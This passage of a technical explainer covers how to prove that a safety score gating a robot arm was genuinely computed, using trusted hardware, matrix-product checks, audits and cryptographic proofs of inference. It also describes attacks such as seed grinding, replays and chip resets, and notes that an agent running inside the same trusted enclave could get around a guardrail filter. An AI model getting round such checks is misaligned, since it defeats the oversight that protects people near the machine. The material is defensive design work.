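2. At the start of a session, the Secure World marks the program and model as secure, which locks out Normal World software. It compares their hash with the stored one and decrypts the private layers.
3. An authorised user, which could be the arm's gate, signs a request that contains a counter and the settings for the run.
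4. The Secure World checks the signature, the counter and the limit on the number of runs. It then disables interrupts, marks the program and model as non-secure again and starts the program.
5. The program reads the sensor, runs the network and returns to the Secure World.
6. The Secure World erases the program's temporary data, locks the memory again, advances the counter and signs the result.

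During the run, the program has no more access to the Secure World than malware would, so a fault in it cannot reach the keys. Malware cannot interfere with the program either, because the chip has a single core and no interrupt can hand control to other code. On a chip with several cores, malware could be running on another core, so this construction would need additional protection. The design also relies on a DMA controller that respects the secure marking, but the Secure World lifts that marking for the run. A builder should therefore run a separate test to confirm that a DMA transfer malware started earlier cannot write to the program's memory during the run.

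The signed statement is

T = Sign(device key, F ‖ u ‖ model ID ‖ In ‖ Out ‖ owner's public key)

F is the program, including its sensor driver. The counter u provides freshness, In contains public settings such as a crop, and Out is the result, which for the arm would be the answer and the score. T leaves out the picture to protect privacy, so an accident investigator could not tell from T which picture led to the decision. The program can solve this by adding a hash of the picture to Out, while the picture is kept in a log.

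A run takes more than a second on the test board, and because interrupts are disabled, the chip cannot respond during that time to an emergency-stop signal that arrives as an interrupt. The score program therefore needs a separate chip from the one that controls the motors. Kiri and colleagues describe a possible extension that would allow interrupts by write-protecting the program and the table of interrupt handlers and including a hash of the table in the proof.

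### What VECODI's two headline figures include

VECODI reduces the code in the Secure World by 95.64%, from 34,865 lines to 1,523, compared with a version that runs the whole program there. Most of that program is the inference library. The 1,523 lines are VECODI's four main functions, but a builder also has to trust Trusted Firmware-M, the existing base system they run on. The reduction protects the attestation key and allows a new camera model without changes to the most sensitive code. The score itself, however, depends on as much code as before. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that an exploitable fault in the inference library could make the score false, although the key would remain safe.

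The reported time overhead averaged 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, over 100 runs. This covers changing the memory settings, preparing and erasing the temporary data, and tracking the program's state. It excludes the signature, because Kiri and colleagues assume that any comparable system would also have to sign its result. The comparison program ran in the Normal World because it did not fit in the Secure World, and both versions read their picture from flash memory instead of a camera.

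| Step | Time on the test board | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise a user | 457 ms | When the user or the limit changes |
| Unlock and check the model | 77 ms | Once per session |
| Run the program | 1,162 ms | Every decision |
| Sign the proof | 230 ms | Every decision |
| Erase the model | 3 ms | Once per session |

A builder who now runs an unsigned classifier can therefore expect each decision to take about 1,392 milliseconds instead of 1,161, an increase of 20%. That is acceptable for an arm that starts a few times a minute.

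Two changes could shorten the signing time. The device could replace the digital signature with a secret key that it shares with the verifier. This is faster, but anyone who holds that key can forge proofs, so it suits a gate in the same locked cabinet better than an outside inspector. The device could also process several pictures in one run and sign the results together, which Kiri and colleagues propose as an extension. One signature could similarly cover all five networks in an ensemble, but with networks of this size the run would take nearly six seconds. Twenty dropout passes would take about 23 seconds, so only scores that need a single pass are practical on a chip of this class.

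The security tests were limited to one attempt per type of attack. The hardware blocked Normal World code's attempts to read the private layers and overwrite the program. The device also rejected a replayed request, a request beyond the limit and one with a forged model identity. The paper excludes physical attacks, including disturbing the power supply or clock and measuring power use, which is a serious gap for an arm in a factory.

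### Binding a score to an attestation on larger machines

Larger score programs need a TEE on a server or industrial computer. These TEEs have no EXEC flag, so the score program instead has the hardware sign a hash of the program's input and output along with the measurement. As Sokolov points out, this is an established pattern: Intel's older TEE, SGX, has a field in its signed report for this purpose, and a TPM accepts extra data in the same way.

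The hardware does not check how the program produced this data, so the signature is just as valid if the program supplies a hash of "empty, 0.03" without running the model. The proof of execution therefore depends on the program's code. The verifier, or someone it trusts, inspects the source once and confirms that the program computes the hash only after a complete run. The measurement then shows that this is the code in the TEE.

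The verifier has to trust everything inside the TEE that can request a signature. Some TEEs protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. If that machine contains a forgotten remote-login service, an intruder can use it to obtain a genuine signature for a score that no model computed. The score program should be the only program in its TEE, or at least the only one there that can request a signature.

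Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail system (March 2026) uses this pattern for an AI agent that answers messages on a chat platform. A wrapper program contains a public safety filter (the guardrail) and its settings. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts. The developer loads the agent only after this measurement, and the agent's instructions remain private. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool requests go through the wrapper. For each message, the wrapper returns the response with an attestation that binds the response to the message.

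The arm could use the same arrangement, with a public score program checking the plans of a private planner. However, the measurement does not cover the agent, even though the agent runs in the same TEE, so an agent that can execute commands there might get around the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text instructions, never as code. For the arm, it is safer to keep the planner outside the TEE, because the score program needs only the proposed motion from it. The arm also needs the hash to include the verifier's nonce, which the original scheme leaves out.

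Running in the TEE added between 25% and 38% to the time for each task. The time for a content check rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds, and for a fact check from about 16 to 20 seconds. These percentages are only rough because times varied so much (the standard deviation of the content check was over 200 milliseconds). Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5 more.

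The hourly rent was 18.5 times as high, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, or about $1,680 instead of $90 over a year of continuous operation. This is mainly because the TEE needs enough memory to hold a complete copy of the filter's software, including a Linux kernel. The ratio would be smaller for a builder whose score program already needs a larger machine than the very small one used for comparison.

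Much of this experiment's classification took place outside the TEE. For the content check, the wrapper used Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter classifier, through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to hosted models. The attestation therefore proved that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter and acted on the answer, but not that Llama Guard computed the answer or which weights it used. The verification detected all the simulated tampering, but none of those tests changed the classifier. An authenticated connection can show that the reply came from the right service, and Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust that service.

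If the arm's camera model ran behind such a service, the provider could replace it with a smaller or quantized version, which would change the scores but none of the measurements. The reported delays are also a poor guide to the overhead of running a classifier inside a TEE, because Jin and colleagues attribute them to encryption and to the relays that carry network traffic in and out.

### Protecting a model on a graphics processor

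The TEE has to include the GPU to prove a large model's computation. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation, and the GPU releases the keys for their shared connection only after a successful check. Data and commands sent between them are encrypted, as is traffic between multiple GPUs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how this protection affects performance by running the same language models with it on and off. The test machine had eight B200 GPUs and used Intel's TDX.

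| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large difference between standard and adapted software on one GPU comes from how they handle the transfer of generated words from the GPU. Normally the GPU returns each word while already working on the next. With the protection on, the standard software has to wait for this transfer, which leaves the GPU idle. The adapted software avoids the wait by moving the transfer to a separate worker.

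These percentages apply to language models that serve many requests at once, not to a camera model that scores one frame at a time. The GPU still calculates at nearly full speed, but each instruction from the CPU to start a calculation, called a launch, takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. If the camera model needs 200 launches per frame, the delay is at least 2.4 milliseconds. Five ensemble members run one after another would add 12 milliseconds, and 20 dropout passes would add 48, more than the 33 milliseconds between two frames.

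Recording the launches once and submitting them as a single unit, called a CUDA graph, removes most of this delay. In a test program with about 181 launches per step, protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds without a graph, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 with one. Processing all members or passes as one batch should help for the same reason.

A shared scoring server also needs testing at full load. On the older H100 GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly constant loss of throughput with the protection on, but the larger of its two models also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. A server that can handle ten work cells without protection may therefore not keep up with all ten once it is turned on.

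Startup is slower too. In one test, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so loading 16 gigabytes of weights would take 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay matters after a power failure but not for individual decisions, because the weights stay on the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes, so a builder has to add that time for every signed score. Some GPU functions are unavailable in confidential mode, and the software then switches to other routines, whose rounding may differ. Their results therefore suggest running the tests that determine the threshold in confidential mode.

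### Why the trusted side has to draw the random numbers

Even a complete and genuine run can give a misleading score if an attacker influences its random numbers. In Monte Carlo dropout, the seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator, determines which parts of the network each pass switches off. Suppose the frame shows a person half hidden behind a pallet, and the score from 20 passes is above the threshold for 95% of seeds. An attacker who can choose the seed looks in advance for one of the other 5%. The gate then receives a low score from the correct program, weights and frame, with a valid proof of execution.

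An attacker who cannot choose the seed can still repeat the run until the score is low. If each new random seed has a 5% chance of giving a score below the threshold, the chance of at least one such score is 64% after 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and over 99% after 100.

The TEE can prevent both by deriving the seed itself:

seed = HMAC(K, n ‖ Hash(x) ‖ Hash(a))

Here K is a secret key that never leaves the TEE, n is the verifier's nonce, x is the frame and a is the proposed action. Nobody outside the TEE can calculate the seed, so the attacker cannot search for a favourable frame beforehand. Repeating the run with the same nonce, frame and action gives the same seed and, apart from rounding, the same score.

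A small change to the frame or the action still produces a new seed. If the program reads the camera itself, every run gets a new seed, because no two frames are exactly alike. The verifier therefore has to issue only one nonce and accept only one result for each proposed action, and limit how many similar proposals may follow. The trusted side should also count the runs, so that the host cannot run the program several times and submit the best result.

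VECODI's signed requests are suitable for this. If only the gate holds the signing key and it issues one request per action, malware on the host cannot start a second run by itself. However, VECODI advances its counter only after a run has finished, so someone who resets the chip halfway through can use the same request again. They have not seen the score by then, but an attacker who can infer it early, for instance from the chip's power consumption, could keep resetting until a run looks favourable. The counter would therefore need to advance before the run starts, which prevents this attack but requires a new request after every genuine power failure.

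## Checking a score that was computed outside trusted hardware

The TEE may have too little memory for the camera model, or the machine's only fast processor may be outside it. Kiri and colleagues ran into the memory problem on their microcontroller, and Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, ran into both problems on a desktop computer. At the time, Intel's SGX gave protected programs 128 MB of memory, while the image classifier VGG16 takes up about 550 MB. A smaller classifier, MobileNet, processed 16 images per second in the TEE and 900 on an unprotected GPU.

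In these cases, the GPU can do the heavy computation, and the TEE can check the result before it signs a score. This works even if the GPU has no confidential computing mode. It makes sense only if checking takes less work than computing, as it does for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds described a fast way to test a matrix product. Suppose the TEE gives the GPU two matrices, A and B, and the GPU returns a matrix C as their product. The TEE draws a random vector r and tests whether

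A(Br) = Cr

The test calculates Br first and then multiplies the result by A, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with n rows and n columns, it takes 3n² multiplications, whereas computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³. With n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion.

Take A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The true product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but the GPU returns 51 as the last entry. If each entry of r is 0 or 1, there are four possible vectors:

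| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | Missed |
| (1,0) | (19,43) | (19,43) | Missed |
| (0,1) | (22,50) | (22,51) | Caught |
| (1,1) | (41,93) | (41,94) | Caught |

The check misses the forgery whenever the second entry of r is 0, because that entry multiplies the false column. This happens half the time.

No forgery can do better than that against random zeros and ones, as a short argument in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) shows. Let D = AB − C. The check passes only if Dr is zero everywhere. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row j and column k. Entry j of Dr is then D_jk · r_k plus terms that do not depend on r_k. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one value of r_k can cancel them. If r_k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of hitting that value is at most one half. If it is equally likely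 to be any of |S| values, the chance is at most 1/|S|, and after t independent repetitions

chance of a miss ≤ (1/|S|)ᵗ

Repeating the check twenty times with random vectors of zeros and ones brings the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product C below one in a million. A single check with vector entries drawn from a range of a million values gives about the same assurance with a twentieth of the work. A correct C always passes, so the check never causes a needless stop.

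The GPU must not have access to r until it has returned C. If it had r = (1,0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check. The protocol in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the inputs and the returned product before drawing secret vectors. Later steps use only the fixed copy, because the GPU could otherwise return a correct matrix in shared memory and overwrite it after the check.

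The saving also depends on the size of the matrices and on the implementation. In *Kernel Contracts* (2026), ten repetitions of the check, run one after another, added 200% to 2,900% to the time of a small multiplication, so checking took longer than computing. With 16,384 rows or more, they added 3% to 12%. Processing all ten vectors together as one matrix made the check at least six times faster on two of the processors tested. A builder with small layers therefore has reason to measure the check's running time before choosing this method.

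### How Slalom checks a whole network

Slalom divides a neural network between the TEE and the GPU. The GPU does the linear layers, which multiply their input by the weights, and the TEE does everything else. For VGG16, the non-linear steps left to the TEE are only about 1.5% of the computation. For the arm, the procedure would be:

1. Before deployment, the developer converts the weights to integers by multiplying them by 2⁸ and rounding. The TEE converts each frame in the same way.
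2. The TEE sends the input of a linear layer to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights and returns the result.
3. The TEE checks the result with Freivalds' method and stops if it is wrong.
4. The TEE scales the result back, applies the non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and continues with the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the TEE computes the score and signs it together with the nonce, frame and action.

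The conversion to integers is necessary because the check tests for exact equality. With floating-point numbers, rounding would often make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even if the GPU had worked correctly. Slalom calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, which is large enough that no value in the tested networks wraps around. The conversion lowered VGG16's accuracy from 71.0% to 70.6%. As with any quantized model, the tests that set the threshold must use the converted version.

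Freivalds' check saves no work when the GPU multiplies a single vector by a matrix, because the check takes about as much work as the multiplication. *Maverick* (2026) points out this limitation, which matters for a gate that scores one frame at a time. A camera model is only partly affected, because its convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in the frame, which amounts to multiplying two matrices. The fully connected layers at the end still multiply a single vector by a matrix.

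Slalom solves this by doing part of the check in advance. For a layer with weights W, the TEE draws a secret vector s and calculates v = Ws once. When the GPU later returns y as the product of x and W, the TEE only has to test whether

y · s = x · v

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The TEE also no longer needs to keep the weights in memory, only s and the vectors v, which reduces the memory for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. The TEE must calculate v itself from weights whose hash it has checked, because otherwise the host could supply a v that matched a different model.

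With these precomputed vectors, VGG16 ran up to 20 times as fast as it did entirely in the TEE. Tramèr and Boneh report speedups of 6 to 20 times across their networks, although the standard version of MobileNet ran only 3.6 times as fast because it does so little computation per layer. An unprotected GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the TEE. For VGG16, the TEE and the GPU exchange over 50 MB per image, so they have to be in the same machine.

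Scores that need several runs multiply this work, but dropout has an advantage over an ensemble because all 20 passes use the same weights. The TEE can therefore draw one random vector and check the 20 results of a layer together. For the same layer of 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes about 17 million multiplications even without precomputed vectors, compared with 336 million for computing all 20 results in the TEE. The five networks of an ensemble have different weights, so each needs its own vectors and checks.

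Precomputing the vectors can make a miss more likely, because Slalom uses the same secret s for every frame. Tramèr and Boneh prove that using s n times raises the chance of a miss by at most a factor of n. With their settings, the chance is below 1 in 22 billion for one run of a 50-layer network. Over a million runs, the bound rises to about 1 in 22,000. The TEE can draw a new s every night while the arm is idle, which limits how many times each s is used.

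Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, defeated the integrity checks of a related family of systems that reused a fixed set of precomputed secret values. A builder should therefore use fresh randomness for each check wherever the machine has the resources, and reuse secrets only if the added risk is provably limited, as it is for Slalom.

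### Language models and approximate checks

Memory is now much less of a problem on servers, because TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine can use terabytes of it. But Slalom's way of splitting work between the TEE and the GPU suits language models badly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a step called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with all earlier ones. This produces tables that grow with the square of the prompt's length, and Slalom's method would send them from the GPU to the TEE for a non-linear step and then back again.

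*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Slalom's way of splitting the work on four language models, using an Intel TDX machine and an unprotected GPU. When the models generated 10,000 tokens, the split was slower than running everything in the TEE. The paper's own system, VeriAttn, also runs the non-linear part of attention on the GPU. The TEE checks the exponentials using the rule that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so it computes one logarithm per row of a table instead of one exponential per entry. VeriAttn was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the Slalom-style split at processing 6,000-token prompts and 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast at generating 10,000 tokens.

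VeriAttn works with floating-point numbers, so it can't require exact equality. It draws r from a normal distribution and accepts C if no entry of (C − AB)r exceeds a tolerance ε, which Chen and colleagues set from honest runs. The chance of accepting a wrong result is at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the error in the worst row. If σ is ten times the tolerance, one check misses the error up to 8% of the time and three independent checks up to 0.05%. If σ equals the tolerance, three checks may still miss it 32% of the time. More repetitions help little against errors well below the tolerance, and an attacker can introduce such errors in every layer.

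Chen and colleagues treat errors within the tolerance as normal variation, citing research in which language models often performed well despite small inaccuracies. That is a reasonable argument about the average quality of a chatbot's answers, but a gate makes a yes-or-no decision, which a small error can change when the score is close to the threshold.

Suppose the tolerated errors can shift the log-odds of "empty", ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.2. A frame with a true score of 0.060 could then come out at 0.050, and one with a true score of 0.050 at 0.041. To be sure that the true score is below 0.05, the gate would have to withhold release unless the reported score is below 0.041. In general, if tolerated errors can lower the score by at most δ, the rule becomes

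release only if reported score < τ − δ

The margin causes some needless stops. Honest runs are not enough to determine δ, because accidental rounding errors partly cancel out, while an attacker can choose errors that all lower the score. The builder has to search for the tolerated errors that lower the score most.

### Running the model a second time

In re-execution, a second computer runs the approved model on the same frame and compares the scores, which requires none of this mathematics. If the second computer is a TEE, the gate might as well use the TEE's score alone. Re-execution is therefore more useful with two ordinary computers that an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time, or for an inspector who repeats logged decisions.

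Rounding can make the two scores differ even if both machines run the computation correctly. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the result can also depend on how many inputs the GPU processes together. For a camera model, the difference will usually be small, but the builder should measure it on the actual machines. For a language model, one different token can change the rest of the answer, so a score based on sampled answers can differ substantially.

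A gate with two live scores can use the higher one and hold the arm if the scores lead to different decisions. An attacker who controls one computer can then stop the arm but can't start it. The gate needs a tolerance only to decide when a discrepancy should raise an alarm. An inspector who repeats a logged decision needs either a tolerance or an integer version of the model that gives the same result on every machine.

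Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a version of this for outside services, in which several providers run the same computation and a referee settles disputes. This method needs only one honest provider, but that provider must have the weights, and the computation must be exactly reproducible.

Some methods avoid both a second run and trusted hardware by looking for statistical signs of forgery. In *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019), a small network learns to predict a fingerprint of the model's output from its input, and the model repeats its answer several times in an order known only to the model's owner. The test's AUC, the probability that a forged result looks more suspicious than an honest one, was 0.98 to 0.99 for random outputs but only 0.87 to 0.88 for old but genuine results. An attacker who wanted to start the arm would replay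 an old "empty" result, and unlike Freivalds' check, CheckNet has no proven limit on how often it misses one.

### Checking only some decisions

An auditor can save work by checking a random fraction q of all runs. If someone forges k of them, the auditor's chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

provided that the selection is independent for each run and the check always recognises a forgery. With q = 10%, the auditor catches a single forgery 10% of the time, at least one of ten 65% of the time, and at least one of 29 about 95% of the time. On average, nine forgeries get through before the first one that the auditor catches.

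Auditing a sample of runs may be enough to deter a company that sells thousands of answers a day and would lose its customers if one forgery were discovered. It does not protect a person in the work cell, because an attacker needs only one forged score. Even if the auditor selects that run, a check that finishes after the arm has moved can't undo an injury. To prevent irreversible actions, the gate has to wait for the check on every run.

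Sampling also works within a single run. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide a language model into parts and have the server commit to the values passed between them. A commitment is a short value, similar to a hash, that prevents the server from changing the data later. The auditor then selects parts at random, and the server has to prove that it computed them correctly. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 parts took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. The seven were the input and output parts, which were compulsory, and five chosen at random from the other 45. If one of those 45 was computed incorrectly, the auditor had an 11% chance of selecting it.

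For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the server proved only five of 163 parts, and the chance of finding one false part was 1.9%. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same manipulation. In a simulated service, users received their answers before the proofs, which took about two minutes per group of requests. When the server changed an answer after making its proof, the check rejected the changed answer only after the user had received it.

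The server must not be able to predict or influence the selection. Lim and Yong tested a version that derived the selection from the server's own commitments. An attacker could change a commitment, see the new selection in 12.5 milliseconds, and repeat this until the selection missed the false parts. The auditor must therefore provide the randomness after the server has committed, just as the TEE must draw r only after the GPU has returned C.

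### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A server can also prove mathematically that it did the entire computation correctly. Many such proofs use the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose a server claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The server adds up the two cases for y and sends the result, h(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
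2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which h(4) = 30. The server now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 30.
3. The server sends g(4, y) = 9 + 12y. The verifier confirms that 9 + 21 = 30.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, for which the last formula gives 69. It calculates g(4, 5) itself and also gets 69.

If the server claims 12 when the true sum is 11, it has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 2 + 8x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost certainly exposes the difference later. The verifier calculates g only once, and would still do so with 30 variables, instead of calculating it for about a billion cases. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

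Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used this fact to check a neural network from its last layer back to its first, without a TEE. The chance of missing an error was below 1 in a billion, and producing the proof added about 5% to the server's work. But the method allowed common non-linear steps only at the end, so the network had to square its values elsewhere. The largest test network had four layers, and the low overhead came from processing at least 256 inputs together.

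Newer systems can prove that the output of an ordinary neural network was computed correctly. They represent each non-linear step as a table of permitted inputs and outputs and prove that every pair the server used is in the table. A commitment to the weights identifies the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it discloses nothing about the weights beyond what the result reveals, so a supplier can keep the model secret from the inspector.

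As Xia and colleagues explain, such a proof replaces trust in a chip manufacturer and its TEE with cryptographic assumptions, and anyone can check it. A stolen attestation key or a physical attack on the server's processor would not help an attacker forge it. The verifier still has to know which commitment belongs to the approved model and run correct software. Some systems depend on parameters that someone must generate honestly. Lim and Yong used test parameters, which are adequate for measuring performance. However, whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs.

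The overhead has fallen quickly but is still high. The table's measurements on language models come from different hardware and settings, so they only give an idea of the scale.

| Reported by | Model and task | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2-7B, using the 2024 system zkLLM | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
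| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, at most 8 tokens | 1,256 s | 26 MiB | 17.7 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |

Solberg's system needs one GPU and takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a result as to compute it. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that it would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. The model must run in an integer version, whose next token matched the original's in 86.3% of cases. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when it handles 24 requests together. But by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token.

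Proofs can be too slow for a gate even when the model is small. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small with only 16 tokens, using 32 processor threads. Much of the work depends on the weights and hardly on the amount of input. When Lim and Yong doubled the maximum length from 8 to 16 tokens, the time rose only from 95 to 99 seconds. They could prove twelve requests together in 182 seconds, about 15 seconds each. Batching helps an auditor who works overnight, but it doesn't help when an arm is waiting to start, because there is only one frame to prove.

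Faster schemes make stronger assumptions. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a complete run of Llama-2-7B in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals selected intermediate values. It relies on what the paper calls separability assumptions, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic ones. Anyone building a gate on this scheme would have to test whether the separability assumptions also hold against someone who wants to lower one particular score.

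Like a signed proof of execution, a proof of inference can tie the score to the weights, frame, action and nonce. It cannot establish that the frame is genuine or the score calibrated, although separate proofs of calibration exist. The arm itself still needs trusted hardware, because malware that controls the computer checking the proof can report a valid proof where there is none. The component that releases the motors therefore has to check the proof itself or receive the result from a computer it can trust. At 135 MiB and 19 seconds per proof, Solberg's system would be too demanding for a small controller.

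## Applying the threshold in hardware and releasing the action

Fixing the 0.05 threshold in a circuit between the arm's controller and its motors offers no protection if malware on the controller can choose the score, because it can send 0.01. The circuit therefore has to establish where the score came from before comparing it with the threshold, and it has to control the motors afterwards.

### The gate's procedure

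In the procedure below, a is the requested action, n a random nonce, S the score as a whole number, T the threshold in the same units, and L how long a release lasts. "Hold" ends the procedure with the motors off.

```
When the host requests action a:
    if attempts = limit, hold and call the operator
    add 1 to attempts and save the new value
    choose a random nonce n and start a timer
    send n and Hash(a) to the score program

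When a signed statement arrives:
    hold if the timer has run out
    hold unless the signature is valid and the measurement approved
    hold unless the statement contains n; then delete n
    hold unless the statement contains Hash(a)
    hold unless the answer is "empty" and 0 ≤ S < T
    pass a to the motors and enable them for time L

In every other case: hold
```

The last line covers crashes, cut cables and unforeseen messages. Railway engineers call such a system "vital", which in the signalling patent *Vital Processing System Adapted for the Continuous Verification of Vital Outputs* means that every output stays in its safe or off state unless the system enables it.

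The gate should check the signature before it interprets any other part of the statement, because the sender may be malware. A fixed message length makes a buffer overflow less likely. Deleting n ensures that the gate accepts only one score per request.

The score program could instead compare the score with the threshold itself and sign only the word "release". The gate would then be simpler, but it could not log how close each score was to the threshold. The threshold would also become one of the program's settings, so every change to it would require a new approved measurement or a separate check.

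### Nonces and counters

A nonce prevents replays and also limits the age of a score. The gate starts its timer when it sends n, so a statement that arrives within 1.5 seconds comes from a run that started no more than 1.5 seconds ago. This works only if the program takes its picture after receiving n. A program that keeps the latest frame in a buffer may combine a new nonce with an old picture.

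A gate without a reliable source of random numbers can send the next value of a counter instead, but malware can predict that value. If the last request was number 500, malware can ask the score program for a statement on number 501 while the cell is empty and keep the statement until the gate sends 501. The score program must therefore accept requests only from the gate, which can sign them as in VECODI.

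The counter also has to survive a power failure. Otherwise an attacker can switch the gate off and on and reuse the statements from its first requests. If the counter advances every 10 milliseconds, saving every value would wear out a flash cell that lasts for 100,000 writes in 17 minutes. The gate can instead save a limit one million ahead of the current value and write again only when the counter reaches that limit, which makes the same cell last about 32 years. After a restart, the counter continues from the saved limit and skips the unused numbers.

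### A local gate or a remote verifier

The gate can check the attestation itself or rely on a remote verifier that returns a signed verdict. Even with a remote verifier, a component next to the motors has to act on the verdict, so the local gate is still needed.

The choice depends largely on the time available. A motion controller might send the motors a new command every 10 milliseconds, while a chat service may take 2 seconds to reply. An attestation that takes about 100 milliseconds uses 5% of the chat service's time but lasts for ten of the controller's cycles. Light in a glass fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a verifier 1,000 kilometres away adds a round trip of at least 10 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for the chat service but takes up a whole cycle for the controller.

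The arm can avoid most of this delay by using one attestation at startup, through which the score program and the gate agree on a secret session key. The program then authenticates each score with an HMAC under that key, which is much faster than a signature. The key exists only in the TEE's working memory, so a restart destroys it and the gate requires a new attestation. The gate still needs a reasonably fast chip. At the speed measured for APEX on an 8 MHz processor, a 64-byte message would take about 7 of the 10 milliseconds.

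The camera delivers a frame only every 33 milliseconds, so faster authentication does not produce a new score every 10 milliseconds. The gate can instead renew the release with each new score and, between scores, check every command against simple limits, such as the approved path and a maximum speed. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend checking plans against physical constraints and adding hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during execution. They list the response time of such safeguards among the measures of whether a system remains controllable.

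A chat service has time to verify every reply remotely, but many services display words as the model generates them. A gate that waits for the complete reply prevents this. Releasing one paragraph at a time partly restores it, but a paragraph already on the user's screen may turn out to be the first half of dangerous instructions.

Remote verification also depends on the network, so the arm stops if the connection fails. A verdict that remains valid for an hour keeps the arm running through short failures, but the gate also keeps accepting a program's scores for up to an hour after the verifier withdraws its approval of the program.

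### Number formats at the threshold

The comparison can go wrong even with a genuine score. Suppose the threshold and the score are both exactly 0.02, so the strict rule should hold the arm. A score program that uses single precision stores the score as about 0.0199999996, while a gate that uses double precision stores the threshold as slightly more than 0.02. The stored score is below the stored threshold, so the gate releases the arm.

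Whole numbers avoid this problem if the builder rounds in the safe direction. In units of 1/65,536, the threshold 0.05 is 3,276.8. The builder rounds it down to 3,276, and the score program rounds every score up. No score of 0.05 or more can then pass, and the only scores held unnecessarily are within about 0.00003 of the threshold. With coarse units and careless rounding, a score above the threshold can pass. In units of 1/256, the threshold is 12.8, which rounds to 13. A score of 0.0507 is 12.98, and a program that discards the fraction sends 12, which passes.

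A score of 1, the worst possible, comes to 65,536 units, which is one more than 16 bits can hold. Many processors then overflow and store 0, the best possible score. If the score is one minus the probability of "empty", this happens when the model is certain that somebody is in the cell. The program should therefore limit the result to 65,535.

Floating-point formats also include "not a number" (NaN), a value for undefined results. An entropy program can produce NaN when a class has probability zero, because it multiplies zero by the logarithm of zero. Every comparison of NaN with a threshold is false. A gate that holds if the score is at least T and otherwise releases would therefore start the arm, whereas a gate that releases if the score is below T and otherwise holds would keep it still.

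### Who may change the threshold

A threshold in read-only memory is the safest against tampering, but a new camera model usually needs a new value. The gate then has to accept changes, and the builder has to decide who may sign them. One suitable format is

R = Sign(owner's key, gate ID ‖ m ‖ T ‖ version)

The gate ID prevents someone from using a record made for a less dangerous machine. The measurement m ties the threshold to one score program, because a threshold of 0.05 may be safe with one model but dangerous with another.

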